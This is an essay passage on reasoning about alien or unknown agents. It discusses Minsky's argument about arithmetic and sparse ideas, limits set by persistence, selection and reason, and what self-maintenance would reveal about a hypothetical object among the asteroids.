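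Minsky also argued that nobody can make a small change to arithmetic. Suppose someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 = 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. After enough repairs, the result is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. If someone instead treats 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Minsky thought such systems were useless for keeping track of real things.

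That last claim is too strong, because clocks use such a system. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A creature whose life depended on tides or seasons might find this kind of arithmetic more useful than ordinary arithmetic. The example only slightly weakens Minsky's main point, because people also understand clock arithmetic and could recognise it in a message.

A stronger objection is that an alien mind might not search the same space in the same order. Which processes count as simple depends on the language used to describe them, and Minsky used Turing machines. The choice of language makes relatively little difference to the length of long programs, but it can matter a great deal for the very short ones he relied on. Many agents also don't need ideas such as arithmetic. A bacterium can find sugar without it, and its descendants may never evolve a use for it.

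Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". He expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways, and perhaps for beings that had evolved far beyond concerns such as survival. He thought people could converse with aliens only if the aliens were motivated to cooperate, and sparseness gives no reason to expect that.

### Persisting, being selected and reasoning

A broader approach asks what limits the kinds of agent that can exist, and looks for the answer in three places:

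- **Being a thing.** An agent has to last long enough for an observer to identify it as the same thing later. It must be separate enough from its surroundings to stay intact, but connected enough to take in what it needs.
- **Natural selection.** If individuals vary, inherit their differences and survive or reproduce at different rates because of them, selection will favour whatever works in their environment.
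- **Reason.** Some truths hold whatever the physical world is like. For example, if a reasoner represents degrees of plausibility by numbers and meets certain requirements of consistency and common sense, those numbers must follow the ordinary rules of probability.

When agents arise from lifeless matter, these limits apply one after another. Selection needs things that last, and it has to produce fairly sophisticated agents before reasoning can affect what they do. A designed agent does not have to go through the same stages.

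The limit on things is the least open to a sceptic's objections, but it is also the least informative, since a stone lasts too. It does not settle whether an agent must last for a second or a million years.

Predictions based on selection assume that the agent has a history of selection, which is doubtful. If the agent is a machine, selection may have shaped only its makers, and a design can go wrong in ways they never intended. If the agent does have such a history, it could support more detailed predictions. Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, ask whether evolved intelligences would share ways of searching, avoiding things and signalling. In a preprint, the biologist Anna Dornhaus argues that life elsewhere may well become as complex as life on Earth and may include good problem-solvers that learn and use tools. But what selection favours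 depends on the environment, and an unknown agent's environment is usually unknown too.

A sceptic would deny that the agent's reasoning follows the rules of probability. The mathematics is the same everywhere, but a mind that breaks those rules can still exist, as human minds show. Breaking them may harm an agent, though perhaps not one that seldom faces difficult choices.

### What self-maintenance supports

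If investigators established that the object among the asteroids maintains itself in the sense of the 2009 definition, they could infer three things about it without knowing its chemistry, history or aims.

The agent needs a source of energy to keep its parts from running down. If it stays in roughly the same state, it must also get rid of about as much energy as it takes in, mostly as heat. Investigators can look for that heat, although a dormant agent might give off too little to detect.

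The agent has some boundary, though not necessarily the surface a camera shows. Part of the agent could be some distance from the rest, as the beaver's dam suggests.

The agent can also continue to exist only under certain conditions. It might fail if it became too hot, lost its supply of energy or suffered too much damage at once, but investigators would have to find out which of these matter and where the limits lie. They should do so carefully, because crossing a limit to find it may destroy the agent.

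None of this implies that the object wants as much energy as it can get. The simulated bacteria that swam according to their own metabolism tended to stop where that metabolism was running well. The object also need not plan for its survival, since replacing worn parts requires no plan.

Investigators cannot tell whether the object is friendly from the fact that it maintains itself. Lichens and wolves both need energy and can survive only within certain limits, but only wolves hunt. Whether the object is dangerous depends on what it uses, how it gets it and whether people are in the way. A system can also maintain itself for a very long time without sending a signal to anyone. If the object turns one face towards the spacecraft's lamp because it collects energy from light, the movement is evidence of what it needs, but gives investigators no reason to think it has noticed them.
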